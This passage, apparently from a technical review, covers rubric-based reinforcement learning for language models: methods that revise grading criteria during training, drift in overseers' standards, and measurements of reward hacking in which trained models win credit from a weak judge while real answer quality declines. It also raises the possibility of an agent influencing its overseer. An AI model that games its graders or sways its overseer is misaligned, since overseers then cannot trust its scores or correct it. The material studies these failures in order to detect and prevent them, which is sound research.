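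| A, D, C | 2/3 (+1.73) | 1/3 (−0.58) | 1/3 (−0.58) | 1/3 (−0.58) | 0.42 |
| A, B, C, D | 3/4 (+1.51) | 1/2 (+0.30) | 1/4 (−0.90) | 1/4 (−0.90) | 0.44 |

Replacing A cuts the mean reward from 0.50 to 0.25, though no output has changed. A chart of training rewards would show a sharp drop. Rewards from before and after a revision are therefore not comparable, which is another reason to measure progress on criteria that stay fixed.

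Replacing criterion B does more damage than replacing criterion A. When B is replaced, output 2's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, so training now discourages that output even though it still has the quality B described. Replacing A keeps output 2 above average, because A didn't distinguish between the outputs.

Adding D to the full list gives exactly the same advantages as replacing A with D, so it makes no difference to the current update whether the overseer deletes a saturated criterion or keeps it. Keeping A may matter later, because if the model stops meeting it, the outputs that fail it will score lower. However, the judge has to check A every time if it stays in the rubric.

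A stricter judge who takes 0.2 off every reward in the group has no effect either, because the mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. COACH likewise ignores any amount that a trainer adds to all her feedback. Raising the standard changes what the model learns only if some of its current outputs meet the new standard better than others. *EvoRS* (2026) makes the related point that a judge can be accurate when tested on a fixed set of examples and still be unable to tell apart the current model's answers to the same question.

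### Where new criteria come from

Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), one of the earliest of these methods, uses a "meta-reward model" to revise the judge's prompt as a whole throughout training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Toward Evaluative Thinking* to make the reward harder to game and to spare people from perfecting the prompt by hand. The same prompt applies to many different tasks, so one bad edit can affect them all.

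*AMARIS* (2026) protects against this by dividing the rubric into an "anchor" set that nobody may change and an adaptive set. The revising model reads summaries of recent outputs, then fills in a form proposing corrections for errors or gaming and ways to make the criteria more demanding. For instance, it might give basic politeness less priority once the trained model has mastered it. Skinner raised the line on the wall in much the same way, but here a language model decides when to raise the standard.

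Online rubric elicitation, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, works on one prompt at a time. They illustrate the need for it with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, but one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about what happens in acid. Someone writing the rubric before seeing that remark would be unlikely to include a criterion about it.

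To find such differences, they sample eight outputs from the model in training and eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, reads the outputs in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It must base each criterion on something in one of the two outputs, not on its own knowledge. A second pass merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge then grades the outputs on the old and new criteria together. Only the original rubric carries over to the next step.

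Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. The update computed from the rubric then differs from the correct update by at most

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] × (total weight of the missing criteria)

The first factor measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, the second factor is 5, and adding the criterion with weight 3 lowers it to 2. However, this reasoning holds only if the new criterion belongs on the complete list and has the right weight. If o3-mini proposes something the overseer doesn't want, the bound no longer applies and the update may get worse.

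*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), a method for training a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model runs a search on each question and writes an initial rubric from what it finds. These criteria apply throughout training. During training, the rubric writer sees all the current answers to a question and the documents each one drew on. It adds positive criteria for strengths the rubric has missed and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to get better citation scores. Because it sees several answers and their sources at once, it has information that the model being trained lacked while writing any one of them.

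New criteria would soon pile up, so RLER discards those that gave every answer the same score. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores had the largest standard deviation. Pass-or-fail scores vary most when half the answers pass, as with the rewards in a percentile schedule, so RLER tends to keep criteria that about half the answers meet. These criteria make comparisons clear but aren't necessarily important. A criterion that rewards a rare strength may be dropped in favour of one that measures a trivial difference but happens to split the group evenly. RLER also discards new criteria that no answer meets yet, like C in the example.

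Criteria can also change independently of the learner's performance. Rubric Dropout, which *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions as a defence against gaming, omits a random selection of criteria at every step.

### Replacing only saturated criteria

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a method around the difference between replacing A and replacing B. Their model writes eight outputs for a prompt, and a criterion can be replaced only if all eight get full marks on it. A second model, GPT-5.4, compares the outputs and writes up to three new criteria for differences that the rest of the rubric doesn't capture. The judge grades the same eight outputs on the new criteria, and the update uses these scores together with the old scores on the remaining criteria. Each new criterion has the same maximum score as the one it replaces, so the reward formula doesn't change. The new rubric is used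 the next time the prompt comes up.

When RARE (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rubric Evolution) was tested on scripts for short videos, all eight scripts for one ghost story got full marks for including the elements the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 replaced this criterion with one about whether the ending explains what came before. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another dropped to zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

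Tian and colleagues compared three instructions for writing replacement criteria. The first asked for criteria that describe a desirable quality, with full marks for an output that fully achieves it. The second asked for criteria that describe a flaw, with full marks for an output that doesn't have it. The third allowed both kinds. They also tried a version of RARE that revises one rubric for each type of video five times during training. It strengthens criteria that have become easy and replaces those far out of reach with easier steps toward them. It rejects any revision that moves the mean reward by more than 0.35.

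Eight outputs are a small sample for deciding that a model has mastered a criterion. If the model meets the criterion nine times in ten and the outputs are independent, the chance that all eight meet it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. RARE would then often replace a criterion that the model still fails one time in ten. When Tian and colleagues examined random subsets of their groups of eight, subsets of four gave a false impression of saturation in 13.2% of cases.

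They also checked whether the model still met criteria after RARE removed them. All the scripts had full marks on these criteria at that point. At the end of the first pass through the training data, 86.6% of the model's new scripts had full marks on them, and at the end of training 90.4% did. The drop to 86.6% could have happened without the model forgetting anything, because RARE removes a criterion right after it is met eight times in a row, and the next batch would probably do slightly worse even if the model hadn't changed.

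### How much revision adds

Tian and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, and tested it on 596 new requests for scripts. GPT-5.4 graded the scripts on twelve fixed metrics, ranging from how well they covered the request to character motivation. The scores are out of 100.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 71.98 |
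| Fixed rubric for each video type | 72.81 |
| RLER, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| MPO, adapted to scripts | 71.61 |
| RARE, one rubric for each video type | 73.89 |
| RARE, new criteria name good qualities | 73.96 |
| RARE, new criteria name either | 74.63 |
| RARE, new criteria name flaws | 75.80 |

The best version of RARE beat the fixed rubrics for each prompt by 3.82 points and the stronger of the two fixed baselines by 2.99 points. Most of the improvement over the original model came from using a rubric at all.

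Criteria that named flaws did better than criteria that named good qualities, possibly because they separated outputs more often and stayed useful for longer. New flaw criteria separated the eight outputs in 78.2% of revisions, against 67.5% for criteria that named good qualities. When the same prompt came up in the second pass, 24.5% of the flaw criteria that had opened room for improvement were saturated again, against 34.1% of the others. Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a flaw tells the model what to avoid but leaves it free to choose a remedy, though they didn't test this explanation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a method whose written criteria name only flaws. A learned reward model continues to score overall quality, and a language model periodically adds penalties for bad behaviour that seems to be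 earning high scores.

The main reason to doubt the script results is that GPT-5.4 wrote the original rubrics, revised them and graded the final test. The models trained on fixed rubrics also learned from GPT-5.4's criteria, but those trained with RARE learned from thousands of its revisions as well. The RARE models may therefore have learned what GPT-5.4 tends to score highly, as well as how to write better scripts.

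Tian and colleagues therefore had five doctoral students in computer science compare 60 pairs of scripts, with three students judging each pair. One script in each pair came from the flaw version of RARE and the other from the model with fixed rubrics for each prompt, and the students didn't know which was which. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13, and the remaining nine pairs were ties or had no majority. If each of those nine counts as half a win, RARE's score is 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 also chose RARE's scripts more often in blind comparisons, so GPT-5.4's preferences can't explain the whole difference. But the students weren't screenwriters, their pairs came from a single training run of each method, and they saw no scripts from RLER or MPO.

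The automatic test also produced an odd result, ranking the small trained model above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 67.43. Sonnet's scripts did very well on causal logic and character, but they earned only about a third of the marks for covering the request and even less for pacing and endings. GPT-5.4 had to give incomplete scripts low marks on these three metrics. Many of Sonnet's scripts probably ran past the length limit, in which case the ranking has little to do with writing ability.

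The cleanest evidence that revision itself helps comes from a smaller experiment. Tian and colleagues took a partly trained model for each video type and continued training two copies of it, one with the original shared rubric and one with its first revision, keeping everything else the same. After 20 steps, the copies with the revised rubric were ahead by 0.79 points on average. The flaw version of RARE also beat fixed rubrics on two other sets of writing tasks, with graders other than GPT-5.4, but the differences were small (8.34 to 8.26 on a ten-point scale and 4.26 to 4.15 on a five-point scale), with one training run each.

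Revising the criteria doesn't always help. In the script experiment, RLER and MPO both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics. But when Shao and colleagues, who designed RLER, left out the evolving criteria in their own experiment, their model scored up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened over 2,500 training steps. The script models trained for only 94 to 132 steps. Shao and colleagues' model also searched the web, so it kept finding facts that could go into new criteria, while a request for a ghost story offers little to look up. Either difference could explain RLER's poor result in the script experiment, as could the changes Tian and colleagues made to adapt the method.

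Rezaei and colleagues likewise report better results from online elicitation than from the same human-written rubrics without additions. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the win rate rose from 46.4% with the fixed rubrics to 54.0% when elicitation used the original model for comparison and 55.0% when it used the previous version. Because language models tend to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also has a version that corrects for length, on which the win rate rose from 28.0% to 31.5% and 30.4%, respectively. The model had scored 28.2% on this version before training, so the fixed rubrics had brought no gain there. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 37.6% and 38.1%.

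They also tried having o3-mini write new criteria from single outputs instead of pairs. This did nearly as well as using pairs on the human-written rubrics, but accuracy on the science questions fell to 33.6%, below that of the untrained model. Adding one fixed list of general requirements to every prompt did worse than using pairs on every measure. The gain therefore seems to depend on comparing outputs, not just having more criteria.

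### What people still do

Collecting fresh human judgements while a model trains is costly and slow. *CARE* (2026) presents online rubric revision as the equivalent of this practice for rubric training. In the methods above, people do some of the work at the beginning or the end, and models do the work in between.

| Method | Writes the first criteria | Revises them | Grades during training |
|---|---|---|---|
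| Online rubric elicitation | Human annotators and subject experts | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| RLER | A language model, mostly from web searches | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| RARE (scripts) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus |

The first column has the most evidence about what is lost when models replace people. Rezaei and colleagues had annotators write roughly 10 criteria for each everyday prompt and 18 for each scientific one. Models trained on these criteria outperformed models trained on o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine measures. Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap on HealthBench, where training with human-written rubrics produced a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written by a model that was given reference answers. Without the reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. A model may therefore be able to take over writing criteria if someone who knows the subject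 has already supplied a good answer.

Rezaei and colleagues had people check which criteria each output met, for several outputs to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared the results with those of various model judges. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges averaged 0.81 on everyday prompts and 0.77 on scientific ones. Errors of this size matter more under GRPO than in an ordinary exam. When nearly all the criteria in a rubric are saturated, a single grading error can be the only difference between two outputs' scores. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, that error then affects training as much as a real difference would.

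No person revised the criteria in any of these experiments. Nobody has compared o3-mini's or GPT-5.4's revisions with those of a human overseer who saw the same outputs, so we don't know whether the models pick out the differences a person would care about. Shao and colleagues did test whether the revisions need a strong model. They replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before this stage of training. The trained model is therefore unlikely to have improved merely by absorbing knowledge from a stronger one.

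*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* removes people from the training loop entirely. A rubric writer earns a reward of 1 if its criteria lead a small, fixed judge to rank two outputs correctly, and 0 if they don't. The pairs, including which output counts as better, come from the trained model's own work.

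## Do adjusted criteria drift toward what the agent already does?

A model that revises a rubric during training usually reads the trained model's latest outputs first. Human overseers also change their criteria after seeing outputs. Some of these changes bring the criteria closer to what the overseer wants, and others bring them closer to what the agent already does. Suppose an editor asks a program for short news summaries that each give the date of the event. After reading fifty of them, she adds a rule that a summary must name its source, because she couldn't check several of the claims. She had always wanted to be able to check claims but hadn't thought to write that down. She also drops the rule about dates, because the program keeps leaving them out and she has stopped minding.

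Criteria drift is any change in an evaluator's criteria caused by looking at the outputs being evaluated, so it covers both of the editor's changes. We can call the first change "discovery" and the second "accommodation".

### Telling discovery from accommodation

Checking whether the criteria became stricter or more lenient isn't enough. The editor might have dropped the rule about dates because she realised her readers see the summaries on the day of the event and don't need the date. That would be discovery, even though it makes the program's job easier.

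A better test is to find a second editor with the same job and show him outputs that always include dates. If he also decides that dates are unnecessary, they probably never mattered much. If he keeps the rule, the first editor probably changed it because of what her program usually produced. Another test is to look at consequences, for example by giving readers undated summaries and counting how many mistake old news for new. The editor's own explanation is weaker evidence, since people can usually find a reason for having relaxed a standard.

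### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people use EvalGen, their tool for evaluating language model outputs. The user marks some outputs as good or bad and chooses criteria, which GPT-4 can suggest. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions to a language model, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

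The participants were software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants who had already built products with language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with a one-sentence description of each. Participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks for these lists while thinking aloud.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had a criterion that every item on a list be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any list that broke it. After seeing how much the lists varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

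This looks like accommodation, and Shankar and colleagues describe such changes as fitting the criteria to the model's behaviour. But the instructions had asked for things that appear in a source like Wikipedia, which has articles on many things that aren't proper nouns, so "all" may have been too strict from the start. Still, "most" would also accept a list with one obvious mistake. Nobody showed these participants another model's lists, so we can't tell from this study which explanation is right.

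The disagreement about hashtags is a clearer case of discovery. The instructions said not to extract hashtags, but some lists included "Nike" where the tweet contained "#Nike". One participant didn't want Nike on the list at all, while another wanted it there without the symbol. The instructions allowed both readings, and the first participant worked out which one they wanted only after grading several lists. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the # symbol and so matched only what the second one wanted.

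Grades can also hide drift. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad. Anyone looking only at the grades would have concluded that this person's standard hadn't changed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs. They compare evaluators to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases come in. The study is too short to test this. Only three participants went back to revise their criteria and checks, though more than half said they would have liked to. With 100 fixed tweets and one unchanging model, people might well stop finding anything unexpected in the outputs after a few hours. That is less likely for an overseer training an agent, because every update can produce new kinds of output.

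### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write criteria before and after seeing models' responses. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person read three requests, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease or for a hint on an algebra problem, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three models' responses to each request and added to or revised their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

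The experts' first criteria drew on their training. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. The models' first criteria mostly restated the request in general terms.

After reading the responses, experts and lay users wrote criteria about things that were missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling because a response had recommended them. This is good evidence of discovery, since the dietitian used outside knowledge to reject the model's advice. The language models mostly turned features of the responses into criteria. In two cases, their criteria contradicted an expert's. One model's criterion required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. Another required a hint to set out the next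 steps in solving an equation, while a teacher wanted it to stop after the first step.

People also based criteria on what was already in the responses. Before seeing them, the dietitians had written no criteria on layout or ease of understanding, but afterwards they averaged 1.4 on layout and 4.2 on ease of understanding. After reading a response that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice, one dietitian wrote a criterion asking for a verdict "right away". The criteria from experts, lay users and models therefore became more alike in the second stage. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit a few examples too closely.

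Dietitians may always have wanted a clear layout and an early verdict but taken them for granted, so the movement of their criteria toward what the agent already did doesn't alone prove that they adjusted their standards to fit it. The experiment also had no control group that reviewed its criteria without seeing any responses, and such a group would probably have added a few too. The dietitians' average number of criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the second figure counts only new and revised criteria, so they may still have cared about this as much as before.

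In current training methods, models do most of the revising, so their behaviour matters more. The five models in this study dated from 2024 or earlier and had only brief instructions, so newer models with better prompts might do more to correct errors. Even so, a model that turns whatever appears in the outputs into a criterion will, by default, fit the rubric to what the trained model already does. For example, if the trained model explains too much, the rubric may start to require excessive explanation.

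### When the agent and the standard both move

EvalGen's users judged a model that wasn't learning from their criteria. In training, the agent improves toward a standard that may itself be drifting toward what the agent already does. Suppose the agent starts at 40 and the standard at 100 on the same scale. In each round, the agent improves by 20% of the gap between them, and the overseer lowers the standard by 10% of that gap as she gets used to what she sees. After one round, the agent is at 52 and the standard is at 94. After two, they are at 60.4 and 89.8. They eventually converge on 80.

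More generally, if the agent closes a fraction b of the gap in each round and the overseer closes a fraction a, the agent covers b/(a + b) of the original distance. Here that is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds of the 60 points. If the agent closed only 5% of the gap per round, it would cover one-third of the distance and stop at 60. In both cases the overseer ends up fully satisfied, and a chart of the remaining gap shows steady progress to zero.

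No experiment has measured these two rates, and real standards don't change this smoothly. But the example shows that even slow accommodation can lower the final result a lot when learning is also slow. This can happen even if the agent doesn't try to influence the overseer, though a capable agent might try.

### Judgments that shift with what is common

Accommodation would make an overseer more lenient toward the agent's habits, but psychologists have found a different shift that can make her stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters gradually made blue dots rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Students who saw a steady proportion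 of blue dots judged the same colours almost identically at the beginning and the end.

The effect persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent. It also appeared with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the ambiguous faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

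An overseer who looks for errors in an agent's work may be in a similar position, because successful training makes errors rarer. Suppose serious errors fall from 50 to 6 per 100 answers, but she now also counts 14 minor slips that she used to let pass. Her tally falls only to 20, so she underestimates the agent's progress. Counting the minor slips may be useful if she wants to keep raising the standard, but not if she is trying to measure improvement.

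The shift can also go the other way. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue. By analogy, an overseer whose agent is getting worse might start to overlook faults she would once have caught, so her standard would fall as well as rise with the agent's performance.

Whether people become stricter when errors are rare also depends on whether they get feedback on their judgments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did it once without feedback and once with feedback after every dot on whether the answer was correct. In both versions, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10%. Once blue was rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had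 no feedback, as in the earlier study, but fewer when they had it. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, so the change was in how readily they called a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. The second pattern also appears in simulated baggage screening, where people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

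Most overseers of open-ended work have no answer key, so we might expect them to become stricter as errors become rare. But an overseer who regularly learns that her alarms were false may become too lenient and miss a rare but serious error. These predictions extrapolate from experiments in which people made quick judgments of dots, faces and short proposals, and did not train anything. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes that other findings suggest the effect depends on social context.

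### A standard with no absolute level

A criterion set by a formula can drift even if nobody's judgment changes. In the earlier example of a percentile schedule, a pupil had to work for longer than the fifth-shortest of his last ten stretches, which was 40 seconds. Suppose he becomes tired or bored and every stretch is half as long as before. If the stretches come in the same order, he earns three rewards in the first ten instead of the usual five. By then the record contains only the shorter stretches, so the standard has fallen to 20 seconds and he again earns five rewards in ten stretches while working half as long.

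The schedule still rewards his longer stretches over his shorter ones, so it doesn't encourage this decline. But it does little to stop the decline, because it sets no absolute level for him to meet. The teacher could set a floor for the standard, or never lower it at all. The table shows how these rules would treat the same ten shortened stretches once the standard has stopped moving.

| Rule | Standard | Rewards in ten stretches |
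|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 seconds | 5 |
| Floor of 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 |
| Standard never falls | 40 seconds | 1 |

To set a floor, the teacher must decide in advance what the least acceptable performance is, which a percentile schedule would otherwise let her avoid. A floor also brings back the weakness of a fixed standard. If the pupil's stretches halved again, the longest would be 22.5 seconds, below the floor, and he would earn nothing however much their lengths varied.

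If the standard can never fall, a lucky run raises it permanently. There is about a 5% chance that the fifth-shortest of ten stretches is one that the pupil normally beats at most three times in ten. Over 200 stretches, or 20 separate records of ten, the chance of this happening at least once is about 62%. So a pupil who isn't improving will probably see his success rate fall from 55% to 30% or less. The rule also puts him at a disadvantage after a good day, because he is held to the higher standard from then on.

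GRPO also doesn't use the absolute level of reward, because it only compares a language model's outputs with one another. As long as the rubric is fixed, the overseer can still see a decline in the average reward. If she relaxes the rubric as the outputs get worse, the average may stay level.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

An engineer can fit a reward to a learner without changing it during training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts choose rewards. When a task's true measure rewards only success, experts usually replace it with more frequent rewards. They try a reward, watch how the agent behaves, and adjust the reward until the agent does well.

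Booth and colleagues found, in computational experiments and a controlled study of experts at work, that this process can overfit the reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. In the earlier two-step task, for example, an engineer who tested the original reward on an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would see the agent go to the goal, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would circle. Because the reward works for the first agent, the engineer may wrongly conclude that it describes the task.

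The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in its situation and set its reward accordingly. This can lead to the same error, because rewards that look sensible one step at a time can add up to an incentive to go in circles.

Rubrics for language models can also be fitted to the learner before training starts. In the script experiment by Tian and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote the first rubric for each request by comparing eight scripts from the untrained model for differences in quality. If none of the eight had a believable villain, GPT-5.4 could not find a difference on that point. A quality that appears in 1% of the model's scripts will be absent from all eight about 92% of the time, and one that appears in 5% will be absent about 66% of the time.

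GPT-5.4 can just as easily miss qualities that all eight scripts share. If none of them contains an offensive stereotype, comparing them gives GPT-5.4 no reason to write a criterion against stereotypes, and training may then introduce some without lowering the reward. Later revisions can add a missing criterion, but only once the model's scripts begin to differ on that quality.

It therefore makes sense to get some criteria from a source other than the agent's outputs. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria before seeing any outputs and, if there is enough time and money, also review the outputs. In Shao and colleagues' training method, a model writes the first rubric from web searches, so that rubric does not depend on the agent.

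### Checking whether the standard has moved

The simplest check is a frozen test, with tasks and criteria that the overseer fixes before training and never uses to revise the reward. Tian and colleagues used twelve metrics this way, basing them on existing ways of evaluating scripts and writing instead of on samples from their own model. A frozen test can't drift, but it also leaves out anything the overseer discovers during training. If the editor learns that sources matter, a test written earlier won't give her program credit for naming them.

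She can get more information by keeping old outputs and grading them again under the new criteria. Suppose her program scored 50 in the first week under the original criteria and scores 70 in the sixth week under revised ones. Three quite different histories could produce this increase:

| What happened | Week 1 outputs, old criteria | Week 6 outputs, old criteria | Week 1 outputs, new criteria | Week 6 outputs, new criteria |
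|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program improved | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| The criteria became easier | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| The criteria came to favour the program's new habits | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

The two middle columns distinguish the three histories, but she would never see these numbers if she graded only each week's new outputs by that week's criteria. The last row is still ambiguous, because her program may have developed a real strength that the old criteria overlooked, or she may have come to like a habit that has no value. To find out which, she would have to go back to the tests for discovery, such as asking someone who has been reading a different program's summaries.

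People who regrade outputs shouldn't know which version of the agent produced them. Otherwise they may expect newer work to be better, or repeat an old grade to be consistent, as the EvalGen participant did. The order of two outputs can also affect a model judge's preference, so Tian and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 judge every pair of scripts in both orders. More than 80% of the preferences stayed the same.

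Hiding the version doesn't help if the graders' taste has already changed. An overseer who has spent six weeks reading one program's summaries may prefer its style without recognizing its work. Some of the graders should therefore be people who haven't seen the agent's outputs before. The experiments with dots also suggest keeping the proportion of good and bad work the same in each test batch. If the week 6 batch contains far fewer errors than the week 1 batch, graders may judge the remaining errors more harshly for that reason alone.

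## How are grading criteria gamed, and does revising them help?

A language model can raise its score under a rubric without writing better answers, even when the rubric stays the same. One way this happens is that the judge mistakenly credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent (a small tube that keeps an artery open) and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

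The other way to game a rubric is to exploit something important that it leaves out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

A better judge would have noticed that the model never asked where the patient lives, but it would still have given the answer about Paris full marks. Fixing that score requires changing the rubric. Rewriting a criterion can also prevent some judging errors caused by vague wording.

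### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured judging errors and rubric omissions separately. To find judging errors, they had different judges grade the same answers with the same rubric. To find omissions, they had strong judges compare answers both with the rubric and without it.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades didn't affect the training.

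Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel judges reject the one with weight 3, and two of them reject the one with weight 2. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

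| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent recent improvements were not real, according to the panel. The problem also occurred in larger versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

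The rate can be misleading because the model writes new answers for each check, so a borderline criterion can gain credit, lose it and gain it again, counting as new each time. The rate can also rise just because real progress slows down. For example, if 40 new credits are wrong, the rate is 40% when another 60 are genuine, but 62% when only 25 are.

Other measures, however, suggest that the model did get worse. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain while the training judge's score kept rising. (The loss is described as a quarter in the paper's text, but the listed scores work out to a fifth.) The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

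### Three ways to mislead a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. One of the study's criteria can illustrate all three groups. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

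- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%):** the answer says that plasma increases more than red cells but doesn't mention the thinner blood, and the judge accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%):** the answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the cause, which the answer never gave.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%):** the answer says that blood volume increases in pregnancy, and the judge accepts a statement on the right topic in place of the right statement.

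The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from checking rubrics in general, not from one model's blind spots. It also means that during training the model simply produced more of the kinds of answer that judges already tended to overrate, without having to discover unusual ones.

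The panel can be wrong too. The researchers measured how well the judges agreed with medical and scientific experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both fields. Some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. That is less of a concern for the weak judge, which scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and whose exploitation rate rose over time.

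### A warning sign inside the model

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the trained model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to a question. Then they calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

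gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The average is over tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means that the model writes almost as it would if it could see the rubric.

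Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target because they score well. In medicine, the panel gave them 0.75 out of 1 before any training, while the model trained with the weak judge never scored above about 0.38 without seeing the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or almost the end, so an overseer relying on it would never have seen a reason to stop.

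However, the gap measures progress toward what the rubric contains, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the last check, even though judges without the rubric by then preferred the model as it was before training.

### Higher marks for worse answers

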